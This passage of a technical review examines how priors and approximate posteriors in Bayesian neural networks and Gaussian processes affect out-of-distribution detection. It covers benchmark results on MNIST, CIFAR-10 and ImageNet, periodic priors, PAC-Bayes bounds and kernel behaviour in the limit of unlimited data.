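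FSP-Laplace depended even more on the choice of context. Cinquin and colleagues measured how accurately a single uncertainty threshold separated in-distribution from OOD images. For a FashionMNIST classifier, the accuracy was 0.994 with KMNIST as context. With uniformly random context it was 0.797, close to the 0.801 of an ordinary Laplace approximation, so the Gaussian process prior alone did not produce the improvement.

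In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view from work on ensembles. Their network has a shared body and several output heads, with a repulsion term that pushes the heads' predictions apart on selected inputs. They consider it infeasible to enforce this diversity over the whole input space of images. Earlier methods enforced it on or near the training data, which can make the heads disagree about examples they should classify confidently. Steger and colleagues recommend applying the repulsion to unlabeled images from other datasets or, if none are available, to training images with their patches shuffled to make the original objects unrecognizable.

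Once we fix a weight prior and a likelihood, the exact posterior does not depend on context points. Rudner and colleagues use context points because computing the divergence over every set of inputs is infeasible. If changing the context set improves detection while the weight prior stays the same, the improvement comes from a different approximation to the same posterior, so it is not evidence that the exact posterior detects OOD inputs well.

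### Training on examples of OOD data

Some methods include OOD examples in the likelihood. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig test four ways of doing this in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021). One adds an extra class for OOD inputs, and another gives them labels spread evenly over the known classes. They found that BNNs trained this way were competitive with non-Bayesian methods that also use OOD examples.

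Formally, the OOD examples can be part of the prior. Let O be a set of such examples and r(w) the product of the likelihood terms for their artificial labels. The posterior is then proportional to

p(w) r(w) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ; w))

and we can treat p(w)r(w), once normalized, as a new weight prior. It makes no use of the real training labels, and Bayes' rule applies to it as to any other prior. EmpCov likewise depends on sample inputs without depending on their labels.

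However, this prior expresses confidence that the classes are equally probable on OOD inputs, which is different from ignorance about the function. For example, suppose there are two classes and 100 nearly identical OOD images, each labeled as half one class and half the other. The likelihood terms favor a logit of zero, and near zero their product is approximately Gaussian with variance 4/100. The logit's standard deviation σ(f*) is therefore at most about 0.2 for such images, and the networks give the two classes nearly equal probabilities.

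A function prior on the logit with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 gives an averaged prediction of 50/50, as does training on OOD images with evenly split labels. Predictive entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but the mutual information is about 0.81 bits under the function prior and less than 0.01 bits after training on the split labels. A detector based on posterior disagreement would therefore rate the OOD images used in training as highly familiar. A detector based on predictive entropy would flag them, but only because the network has learned from the artificial labels to treat them as ambiguous.

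When a network is trained with an extra class for OOD examples, detection becomes ordinary classification, and the predicted probability of that class can serve as the score. Posterior disagreement may still help detect OOD inputs unlike any of those examples, but for such inputs it depends on the function prior, as it does without OOD training.

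## Detection results on images and other real data

Much of the evidence on how priors shape uncertainty comes from problems with one or two input dimensions, where we can plot σ(f*) over the whole input space. Images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers usually judge uncertainty on them by the AUROC against a few chosen out-of-distribution datasets. Some priors that do badly on two-dimensional problems do very well by this measure.

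### Exact inference on handwritten digits

D'Angelo and Henning split the MNIST digits into five tasks, each with two digits to tell apart (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). They used exact Gaussian process regression, with only 1,000 training images per task to limit the computation. They used σ(f*) to detect OOD images, which were either digits from the other four tasks or clothing from FashionMNIST. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

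| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Error function, one hidden layer | 98.76% | 0.884 | 0.996 |

The kernels rank differently on images than on the two-dimensional problems. On clothing, the ReLU and error-function kernels beat the squared-exponential kernel at every length scale. On the other digits, the kernels perform about equally, except for the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1. The AUROC for other digits also varies between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, much larger than most differences between kernels.

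None of these scores depends on what the model learned about digits, because σ(f*) would have been the same with random labels. With a fixed kernel, the detector measures only how well the training images cover a new image, using the similarity that the kernel defines.

The ranking changes partly because of the scale of the inputs. Biases largely fix the ReLU kernel's problems near the origin, where the constant coordinate they add is large compared with the others. The kernel divides x · x' by the number of input coordinates, d, so the relevant measure of distance from the origin is the length of x divided by √d. This ratio is about 6 on the outer ring of the two-ring problem. For a 784-pixel image with values between 0 and 1, it cannot exceed 1, and for a typical MNIST digit it is about 0.33. With a bias variance of 1, the digits are therefore all close enough to the origin for biases to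 largely fix the kernel, and its prior variance is almost the same for all of them.

The kernel then behaves much like a stationary kernel with a long length scale, and long length scales did best on clothing. Results improved steadily from ℓ = 1 to ℓ = 10 for the squared-exponential kernel, and the cosine kernel also improved as its length scale grew. Clothing images also have many bright pixels near the edge that are dark in most digits. A kernel with a long length scale can still detect this difference, because training on 1,000 digits provides little information about how the function responds to those pixels. The other digits mostly use the same pixels as the training digits, which may be why no kernel detected them nearly as well as clothing.

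Rounding may have contributed to the low scores at ℓ = 1. Two random MNIST digits are typically about 10 units apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even a training image 6 units away lowers the variance by only about e⁻³⁶, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is close to the smallest difference from 1 that double precision can represent. Many digits and clothing images may therefore have received the same computed variance, even though their exact variances differ.

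### Planes through image space

To understand the scores, D'Angelo and Henning plotted the uncertainty on two-dimensional planes through the 784-dimensional image space, each defined by three images. One plane contains the ordinary test image with the highest uncertainty and the two training images closest to it. Another contains the clothing image with the lowest uncertainty and its two closest training images.

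With the squared-exponential kernel and ℓ = 5, uncertainty was low only near the training images. The ordinary test image lay outside this region, while the clothing image lay inside it because its pixels were closer to those of the training digits. In two dimensions, by contrast, D'Angelo and Henning had chosen OOD regions that were far from the data, as measured by the same distance that the kernel uses.

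The ReLU kernel's uncertainty was not always lowest at the training images. The points of lowest uncertainty in its planes barely looked like digits, and the most uncertain ordinary digit was much more uncertain than the least uncertain clothing image. So the model assigned very low uncertainty to some inputs unlike its training data, as it did in two dimensions.

These plots are compatible with an AUROC of 0.995 because they show extreme cases. Each task has about 2,000 test digits and FashionMNIST has 10,000 test images, so there are about 20 million pairs. With an AUROC of 0.995, the detector ranks about 100,000 of these pairs incorrectly. The blends of images that fill the rest of each plane do not affect the AUROC, because neither dataset contains them.

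### Infinitely wide networks on photographs

In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested infinite-width priors on CIFAR-10. In their classifier, each class's logit is an independent draw from an NNGP, and softmax turns the ten logits into probabilities. The posterior has no exact formula, so they sampled it with elliptical slice sampling, a Markov chain method designed for Gaussian priors. For comparison, they trained finite networks in the ordinary way, with the same depth, activation function and initial weight variances.

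| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Calibration error on CIFAR-10 | Mean confidence on SVHN | Mean confidence on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained | 48.7% | 0.209 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Fully connected, infinite-width posterior | 51.8% | 0.072 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Convolutional, trained | 57.6% | 0.283 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Convolutional, infinite-width posterior | 60.9% | 0.031 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

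The infinite-width models were more accurate, better calibrated and less confident on OOD images than the trained networks. Adlam and colleagues conclude that the trained networks' overconfidence comes partly from ordinary training, not from the prior implied by their random starting weights. The comparison supports this fairly well, although the trained networks also differ in having finite width.

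Low confidence on OOD images helps a detector only if the model is more confident on familiar images. We can estimate the difference, because the average confidence on a test set differs from the accuracy by at most the calibration error. For the convolutional infinite-width model, this puts the average confidence on CIFAR-10 between 0.58 and 0.64, so confidence drops by 0.12 to 0.18 on SVHN. The trained convolutional network had an average confidence of at most 0.86 on CIFAR-10, so its drop is at most 0.14.

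The infinite-width model may therefore have little or no advantage at detecting house numbers, even though its confidence on them is far lower. Its advantage is clearer on CIFAR-100, where its confidence falls by at least 0.10 and the trained network's falls by at most 0.05. The AUROC depends on how widely confidence varies within each dataset as well as on the averages.

Adlam and colleagues also treated the class labels as regression targets, which makes the posterior exact, and compared kernels on CIFAR-10 images with various corruptions. The fully connected NNGP and the squared-exponential kernel performed similarly, with median accuracies of 56.1% and 56.6% and median calibration errors of 0.039 and 0.052. A convolutional kernel reached a median accuracy of 65.9%. The results for the first two kernels were again very similar when they were applied to features from a pre-trained network.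 These experiments tested calibration, not OOD detection, but as in the digit experiments, the difference between a ReLU-type kernel and a squared-exponential one is much smaller on images at their usual scale than it looks on two-dimensional inputs.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on CIFAR-10

The 2021 experiment by Izmailov and colleagues is still the closest thing to a test of the exact posterior for finite networks of realistic size. They ran three chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer residual network, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation, and kept 240 samples from each chain. The run took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

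They compared it with an ensemble of separately trained networks and with two methods designed for OOD detection. ODIN adjusts the temperature of the class probabilities and slightly perturbs the input to make confidence more informative. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, accounting for the features' covariance. The table gives AUROCs.

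| OOD data | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

Izmailov and colleagues describe this as good performance. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo beat the ensemble on both datasets, but by only 0.004 on CIFAR-100, and both specialized methods did far better than it on SVHN. The Mahalanobis result suggests that a network's internal features contain much information about whether an image is a house number that the averaged class probabilities do not capture.

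The comparison does not include an ordinary single network, so it does not show how much of the performance comes from averaging over the posterior. Results from other papers suggest that the network and its training can matter more than this averaging. MAP networks reached 0.947 in Rudner et al. and 0.958 in Kristiadi et al. on the same task, detecting SVHN images with a CIFAR-10 classifier. These numbers are not directly comparable with 0.881 because the architectures and training procedures differ.

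The detection score was the probability of the predicted class, averaged over the sampled networks. Both ambiguity in the input and disagreement between the networks can lower this score, but in some cases it may have mostly reflected disagreement. For some test images, each sampled network gave the correct class a probability near either 1 or 0, so the average for that class was roughly the share of networks that predicted it. It is unclear how often this happened on SVHN or CIFAR-100.

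Izmailov and colleagues used the Swish activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU, because the sampler accepted more proposals with it. Theorems about piecewise linear networks therefore don't strictly apply to their network. The chains' predictions mostly agreed on ordinary test images, but that check did not include the OOD images. Running two or three chains instead of one, with the same total computation, improved ordinary test performance only slightly, which is some evidence that the chains were not stuck in regions with very different predictions.

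Izmailov and colleagues also found that a wide range of prior variances gave similar accuracy and likelihood on test images, and concluded that architecture matters more than the weight prior. Uncertainty on OOD inputs may still depend on the prior variance.

### Approximate posteriors with small training sets

More recent comparisons mostly use approximations to the posterior that need little enough compute for ordinary work. These comparisons are good evidence about the approximate methods, but a strong or weak result could come from the approximation instead of the exact posterior.

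Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained Bayesian classifiers on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST images. They used variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight and averaged over 500 sampled networks. Small training sets are a natural place to look for a Bayesian advantage because many networks remain plausible given so little data. The OOD datasets contained images of clothing, Japanese characters, letters in various fonts, and handwritten characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot).

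| MNIST training images | Accuracy, Bayesian | Accuracy, single network | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, single network's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92.6% | 84.2% | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.468 |
| 1,000 | 95.2% | 88.3% | 0.904 | 0.918 | 0.733 |
| 5,000 | 97.9% | 97.0% | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.794 |

The Bayesian networks detected out-of-distribution inputs much better than the single network at every training set size. With 500 images, the single network also misclassified about twice as many digits, so part of its disadvantage may reflect a generally poor fit. With 5,000 images, the accuracies were close, but the Bayesian networks were still much better at detection.

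The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the posterior. Raina and Schmah trained the single network by approximate maximum likelihood, so it lacked the regularization that the prior gave the Bayesian one. A MAP estimate with the same prior would have been a closer comparison. They also used a tenth of the usual weight on the term that keeps the variational approximation close to the prior. This in effect counts every training label ten times, so the approximation is fitted to a narrower distribution than the true posterior.

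The Bayesian advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah started from a network pre-trained on many photographs, centered the prior on its weights, and used 5,000 training images. Averaged over four OOD datasets, predictive entropy scored 0.912, compared with 0.905 for the entropy of an ordinary fine-tuned network, while mutual information scored only 0.687.

It failed most severely on photographs of textures. A threshold that caught 95% of the textures also flagged 55% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC was 0.564. These figures imply that a randomly chosen flagged CIFAR-10 image had higher mutual information than a random texture more than 75% of the time. The sampled networks therefore disagreed more about many familiar photographs than about most textures, although detection relies on them disagreeing more about unfamiliar images.

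Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, which was a single Gaussian for each weight instead of the mixture of two Gaussians they used for MNIST. The prior may be the cause, but the experiments also differed in dataset, architecture and pre-training, so they do not isolate its effect. The approximate posterior had an independent Gaussian for each weight in both experiments.

They got better results from the logits. For each image, they averaged the logits over the sampled networks and used the largest average as a measure of familiarity. This score reached an average of 0.926 on CIFAR-10, against 0.907 for the fine-tuned network's largest logit. An average logit doesn't measure how much the networks disagree, so the improvement shows that averaging over weights can help detection even when the score isn't a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

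### The 2026 comparison on ImageNet

Hofman and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in November 2026, covering more than 20 uncertainty methods. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The "near" OOD datasets contain classes that resemble the training classes. The "far" ones include photographs of textures and, for ImageNet, plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the methods.

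| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Variational BNN | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
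| Same ensemble with a score based on probability ranges | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The variational BNN did no better than a single network on ImageNet and clearly worse on CIFAR-10. It again used an independent Gaussian for each weight, and on ImageNet Hofman and colleagues gave it a prior centered on pre-trained weights, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On distant ImageNet inputs, the Laplace approximation scored 0.821 and the variational BNN 0.778. Since two approximate Bayesian methods can differ this much, we can't infer from either score how well an exact posterior would do.

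A deep ensemble improved on the single network in all four columns. On the far ImageNet datasets, temperature scaling without an ensemble achieved more than half of that improvement, even though it adds no information about disagreement between networks.

The method in the last row of the table uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so the two differ only in their score. For each class, the method takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. Its score is the difference between the largest and smallest entropy possible for class probabilities within these ranges. On the far CIFAR-10 datasets, changing the score raised the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952, a bigger gain than the ensemble made over the single network.

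SNGP, which puts a Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel on learned features, did worse than the single network throughout, but this is not strong evidence against the idea behind it. SNGP's protection against feature collapse requires each residual branch to shrink distances. Hofman and colleagues instead allowed each layer a spectral norm (the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance) of up to 6, which is too loose to guarantee that different images keep different features.

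On ImageNet, a set of ten variational BNNs with different prior variances reached 0.800 on the near datasets and 0.823 on the far ones, well above a single BNN. The different priors may have contributed to this improvement, since theory strongly links uncertainty to the prior, but they may not be its main cause. The method also combines ten separately trained approximations, and it uses the set of all mixtures of their ten averaged predictions instead of a single average.

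### Which measure of disagreement works best

Hofman and colleagues repeated their OOD tests on the same networks with three measures of disagreement. Mutual information did best for almost every method and dataset, as it had in the 2025 experiments in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. A measure based on the squared differences between class probabilities was usually slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and worse by a larger margin on ImageNet. A third measure, based on zero-one loss, did much worse because it gave most inputs, whether in-distribution or OOD, a score of exactly zero.

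In detecting SVHN images with a CIFAR-10 classifier, the deep ensemble had AUROCs of 0.948, 0.938 and 0.877 for the three measures, and the variational BNN had AUROCs of 0.836, 0.840 and 0.714. The conclusion of a comparison between inference methods can therefore change if a different measure is used for each method.

This test compares measures of disagreement with each other, so it does not show that mutual information beats predictive entropy. In Raina and Schmah's experiments, predictive entropy had the higher average in three of the four settings. Which measure scored higher also depended on the OOD dataset. With 500 MNIST training images, mutual information scored 0.861 on Japanese characters and predictive entropy scored 0.753, but on Omniglot mutual information scored 0.939 and predictive entropy 0.991. Ambiguous familiar images raise predictive entropy, but in these benchmarks a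 poor estimate of disagreement often seems to be the bigger problem.

### Why chosen datasets cannot cover all novel inputs

An AUROC is the share of in-distribution inputs that score lower than an OOD input, averaged over the OOD inputs in the test. If 99% of the OOD inputs come from a source with an AUROC of 0.995 and the other 1% come from a source on which the detector always fails, with an AUROC of 0, the overall AUROC is still 0.985.

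A detector can do well on a test and still do badly on data from sources the test leaves out. If it catches all 10,000 clothing images in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 0.03% of images from the same source. This bound doesn't apply to images from other sources, and D'Angelo and Henning point out that OOD inputs include everything outside the training distribution. In a high-dimensional space, no collection of datasets comes close to covering all of those inputs.

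The two-ring problem shows how much the choice of test inputs can matter. A ReLU network's uncertainty is very high well outside the outer ring and low in the gap between the rings. The same network with the same posterior would therefore get a high AUROC if all the OOD test inputs came from outside the outer ring, and a low one if they all came from the gap. We can see both regions on a plot in two dimensions, but with images we usually don't know which kind of region a test dataset comes from.

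Test images labeled as OOD may not actually be OOD. Earlier OOD datasets for ImageNet contained images of ImageNet classes, which a detector should not flag as unseen classes. NINCO, one of the datasets in the comparison by Hofman and colleagues, was created partly to fix this problem. Each of its 5,879 images was inspected individually to make sure it contained no object from an ImageNet class. The images are therefore reliable examples of unseen classes, though not necessarily representative of all unseen classes.

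A single clearly novel input with low uncertainty refutes the claim that uncertainty is high on every novel input. D'Angelo and Henning's planes through image space contain such inputs, even for a model with an AUROC of 0.995. Confirming the claim would take a mathematical guarantee, such as the lower bound on the squared-exponential kernel's variance far from the training data. But that bound covers only inputs that are far from the training data in the distance the kernel uses, and some clothing images are not far from it in pixel space.

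## Why better prior knowledge and more data can lower uncertainty on novel inputs

A model can be confident far from its training data because its prior is good. Building a true fact about the function into the prior, such as that it is periodic, improves predictions and may also remove uncertainty about inputs unlike the training data. D'Angelo and Henning use such an example to argue that good generalization can conflict with high uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs. More training data can have a similar effect, because labels that determine the function in one region may also determine it elsewhere.

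### A periodic prior

D'Angelo and Henning drew 35 training inputs uniformly between 0 and 12.5 and labeled them with sin(x) plus noise. They fitted one Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel and another with a periodic kernel, the exp-sine-squared kernel. For a function with period 2π, this kernel is

k(x, x') = exp(−2 sin²((x − x')/2)/ℓ²)

Two inputs a whole number of cycles apart have a prior correlation of 1, so every function drawn from this prior repeats exactly.

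| | Squared-exponential kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −27.6 | −23.5 |

The periodic prior did better on both measures. The test errors are noisy, with reported spreads of 0.016 and 0.008, but the gap in log marginal likelihood is several times its spread. On average, the labels were about e⁴·¹, or 58, times as probable under the periodic prior.

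However, the periodic model cannot detect OOD inputs, because its uncertainty is the same at matching points of every cycle. With a single label at 0 and noise variance 0.02, its posterior variance is 0.02 at 0, 2π and 2,000π, whereas the squared-exponential kernel gives a variance of nearly 1 at 2π and beyond. The training range covers almost exactly two cycles, so if the OOD inputs are spread evenly over the next thousand cycles, the AUROC is about 0.5.

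The paper gives the noise a standard deviation of 3, which does not fit these results. With that much noise, even estimating a single constant by averaging 35 labels has an expected squared error of 9/35, or 0.26. If the model assumed this noise level, the log marginal likelihood of any 35 labels could not exceed −70.6.

A standard deviation of about 0.3 fits much better, so the 3 is probably a misprint. Each coefficient a model estimates then adds roughly 0.09/35, or 0.0026, to the squared error. By this rough measure, the errors in the table correspond to about 5 coefficients for the periodic kernel and 11 for the squared-exponential kernel. This is plausible because the periodic model learns one cycle from all 35 labels, while the squared-exponential model learns each cycle separately.

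### What the PAC-Bayes bound rewards

D'Angelo and Henning explain the better generalization with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how large a model's average loss on new data can be. Let p be a prior over functions, chosen before seeing the data, and q the posterior. Write R(q) for the expected loss of a function drawn from q on a new example, and R̂(q) for its average loss on the n training examples. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then for any β > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

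R(q) ≤ [1 − exp(−βR̂(q) − (KL(q ‖ p) + log(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−β))

The bound is low if the posterior q fits the training data well and stays close to the prior p, so that the divergence KL(q ‖ p) is small. D'Angelo and Henning set β = 2 and δ = 0.05. With 35 examples and a training loss of 0.1, increasing the divergence from 5 to 10 raises the bound from 0.40 to 0.50.

A prior that already favors the right kind of function needs less correction from the data, and the generalization bound was lower for the periodic kernel. The log marginal likelihood has a similar trade-off because it equals the posterior's average log-likelihood on the training labels minus the same KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that restricting the prior helps generalization, but high uncertainty on OOD inputs requires a rich prior.

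However, the bound does not force this conflict. It concerns only new inputs from the training distribution, and for a Gaussian process the divergence depends only on the function's values at the training inputs. Given those values, the prior and the posterior agree about the rest of the function. We can therefore add as much prior uncertainty as we like elsewhere without changing the bound. For example, let

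f(x) = g(x) + b(x)u(x)

where g has the periodic kernel, u is an independent function with the squared-exponential kernel, and b(x) is zero between 0 and 12.5 and rises to 1 outside that range. This model has the same test error, marginal likelihood and PAC-Bayes bound as the periodic one, but its variance far from the data is higher by 1.

Choosing b requires knowing in advance where the training inputs can occur. D'Angelo and Henning note that modelers often add prior knowledge without regard to this region, in which case the knowledge also applies outside it. The model with b also loses accuracy beyond the training range, so the goals of accurate predictions and high uncertainty there still conflict.

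Li and colleagues found this kind of conflict in image classifiers. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with additional images from other classes, on which it had to spread its probability evenly. The additional training improved detection on most datasets of unfamiliar classes, though not on MNIST digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on corrupted images of the familiar classes and on images of those classes from other collections. These were single networks trained on OOD examples, so the result doesn't measure the trade-off for an exact posterior.

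### Whether confidence outside the data is a mistake

If the function repeats forever, the periodic model's confidence is justified, because its predictions a thousand cycles away are as accurate as those inside the training range. Only a user who wants σ(f*) to indicate where the training inputs lie would consider the low uncertainty there a fault.

The model's confidence is misplaced if the pattern stops outside the training range. Suppose the true function is sin(x) up to 12.5 and zero afterward. The model would continue to predict a wave, with errors of up to about 1, compared with a typical error of √0.014, or 0.12, in the training range. Its posterior uncertainty would stay low because the prior ruled out functions that stop repeating, and no label from the training range could have revealed the error.

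D'Angelo and Henning argue that predictions outside the support of p(x) have to rely on prior knowledge, because the data provide no direct evidence about the function there. They compare the periodic kernel to EmpCov, the prior based on the covariance of the inputs. Both encode assumptions about how to generalize to shifted inputs. Low uncertainty on an OOD input is therefore trustworthy only to the extent that the assumption behind it is.

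### Uncertainty about labels

Li and colleagues make a broader objection that does not depend on special prior knowledge. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, while the goal of OOD detection is to determine whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier can therefore be uncertain about a familiar input that is ambiguous, or confident about an unfamiliar input that is easy to assign to a known class.

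In tests on ImageNet, classifiers were uncertain about some in-distribution inputs and confident about some novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label. When only these photographs served as the in-distribution data, the AUROC for separating them from images of unseen classes was only about 0.6. Classifiers were so confident about photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, that detection was close to chance. In a smaller test, a network trained to distinguish automobiles from trucks confidently labeled dogs as trucks.

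The problem also occurs with text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used sentence pairs based on image captions as OOD data. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted at least 95% of the caption-based pairs, so at that threshold the detector did no better than chance.

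These tests used the outputs of single networks, so they do not measure how much networks drawn from the posterior disagree. Ambiguous photographs do not necessarily increase that disagreement. The confident errors are more relevant. If wheels and large metal surfaces distinguish automobiles from airplanes, many plausible networks may rely on those features, and they may therefore agree about an unfamiliar vehicle.

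Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell ImageNet features from the features of OOD images, using examples of both. Even with features from a very large pre-trained network, the classifier fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult dataset. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses these features, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might do better. But if the network maps OOD and in-distribution images to the same features, which is called feature collapse, no posterior over the last layer can tell them apart.

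### A three-class experiment with more data

Li and colleagues object to epistemic uncertainty as a way to detect OOD inputs because it shrinks as training data accumulate. They argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior over the weights collapses to a point, leaving no epistemic uncertainty. Inputs from other distributions still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't be measuring whether an input is OOD.

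In one experiment, a linear layer was trained to classify images as airplanes, dogs or trucks, using features from an image network trained on ImageNet. The posterior over the layer's weights was estimated with a Laplace approximation. As the training set grew, the posterior became narrower and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of the MAP estimate.

The experiment shows that contraction can harm detection, but the effect depends on the score. Li and colleagues used the highest class probability in the averaged prediction as their score. In the two-class approximation of Kristiadi and colleagues, this confidence rises with z = m/√(1 + (π/8)v), where m is the average logit and v is its variance. As v approaches zero, the confidence depends only on m, as it does for a MAP estimate.

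Suppose the average logit is 4 for a familiar input and 6 for a novel one. Suppose also that 100 times as much data divides both variances by 100 without changing the averages.

| Training data | Input | Variance v | σ(f*) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Familiar | 1 | 1 | 0.967 |
| Little | Novel | 25 | 5 | 0.861 |
| 100 times as much | Familiar | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.982 |
| 100 times as much | Novel | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.997 |

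With little data, confidence and σ(f*) both rank the novel input correctly. With more data, confidence ranks the novel input as more familiar than the familiar one, but σ(f*) is still five times as large for the novel input.

Linear regression on fixed features shows what happens to the ranking in general. Write φ for the features of an input and C for the average of φφᵀ over the training distribution. If the features vary in every direction, the posterior variance for large n is approximately

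(s²/n) φᵀC⁻¹φ

Dividing every variance by n does not change how inputs are ranked, so as n grows, the AUROC of σ(f*) need not approach 0.5. It approaches the AUROC of φᵀC⁻¹φ, a score closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. Directions in which the training features never vary keep their prior variance, so a novel input in such a direction stands out more with more data.

More data also reduces disagreement about new in-distribution inputs, which can improve detection. In Raina and Schmah's experiments on small training sets, the AUROC for mutual information rose as they added digits. Li and colleagues' statement that Bayesian methods get worse at detection with more data is therefore not true in general.

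### Unlimited data in three kinds of model

Li and colleagues say that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data, while D'Angelo and Henning expect that disagreement outside the support of p(x) may survive. Each claim holds for some models, because the function prior determines how much a function's values inside the support constrain its values outside it.

In a linear model with one weight, f(x) = wx, uncertainty about f shrinks toward zero at every input as the training data grows. If w has a standard normal prior, the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise variance is 0.02, then the posterior variance of f(x*) is x*²/(1 + Σxᵢ²/0.02). At x* = 10, which is outside the training range, this variance is about 0.6 with 10 labels and 0.006 with 1,000. A detector with a fixed variance threshold of 0.01 would therefore flag this input after 10 labels but accept it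 after 1,000.

Even here, the AUROC of σ(f*) is 1 for any finite amount of data, because the variance is higher at every input beyond the training range than at any input inside it. But all the variances shrink toward zero as the amount of data grows, and once they are tiny, small errors in an approximate posterior can outweigh the differences between them.

With a Matérn kernel, a Gaussian process stays uncertain at inputs away from its training data, however much data it has elsewhere. In *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, Vazquez and Bect (2009) study noise-free Gaussian process regression, also called kriging. They define a kernel as having the "No-Empty-Ball" property if the posterior variance at x can go to zero only when training inputs come arbitrarily close to x. They prove that a stationary kernel has this property if its spectral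 density falls no faster than some inverse power of the frequency, which is true of every Matérn kernel.

The proof uses a smooth bump that is nonzero at x but zero at every training input. If this bump were the true function, every label would be zero. Predictions are weighted sums of the labels, so the model would predict zero at x however many labels it had. If the variance at x went to zero, predictions there would have to become exact for every function in a certain space. For kernels that satisfy the condition, that space contains such bumps, so the variance cannot go to zero.

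A squared-exponential kernel does not have the No-Empty-Ball property. Vazquez and Bect prove that if the training inputs fill any small ball, the posterior variance goes to zero at every input, however far away. This happens because the functions associated with this kernel are analytic, so their values on any interval determine them everywhere. Infinite smoothness alone would not be enough, since an infinitely smooth function can be zero on one interval and nonzero on another.

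The difference between the two kinds of kernel is gradual. The table assumes one input variable, a length scale of 1, and unlimited data that have determined the function on an interval. It gives the posterior variance at two distances beyond the edge of that interval. A larger ν means smoother functions.

| Kernel | One unit beyond the data | Three units beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.86 | 0.998 |
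| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.67 | 0.998 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.46 | 0.997 |
| Matérn, ν = 21/2 | 0.0006 | 0.91 |
| Squared-exponential | 0 | 0 |

Smoothness has a similar effect near the data. According to the review *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), as training inputs become dense around a point, the posterior variance there falls faster for smoother kernels. A model with a smoother prior thus learns faster inside the training region and has low uncertainty farther outside it, provided the true function is as smooth as the prior assumes. Stein's 1999 book *Interpolation of Spatial Data: Some Theory for Kriging* recommends Matérn kernels for spatial data, in part because they are flexible.

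### How much data the squared-exponential limit requires

For a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, the limit is far out of reach in practice. A random function from this prior has the form

f(x) = e^(−x²/2) Σₖ aₖ xᵏ/√(k!)

where k runs from 0 upward and the coefficients aₖ are independent standard normal variables. Data from any interval around zero determine all the coefficients in the limit. If we know only the first m of them, the variance left at x is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean x² is at least m. At x = 3, knowing ten coefficients leaves a variance of 0.41, and knowing twenty leaves about 0.001.

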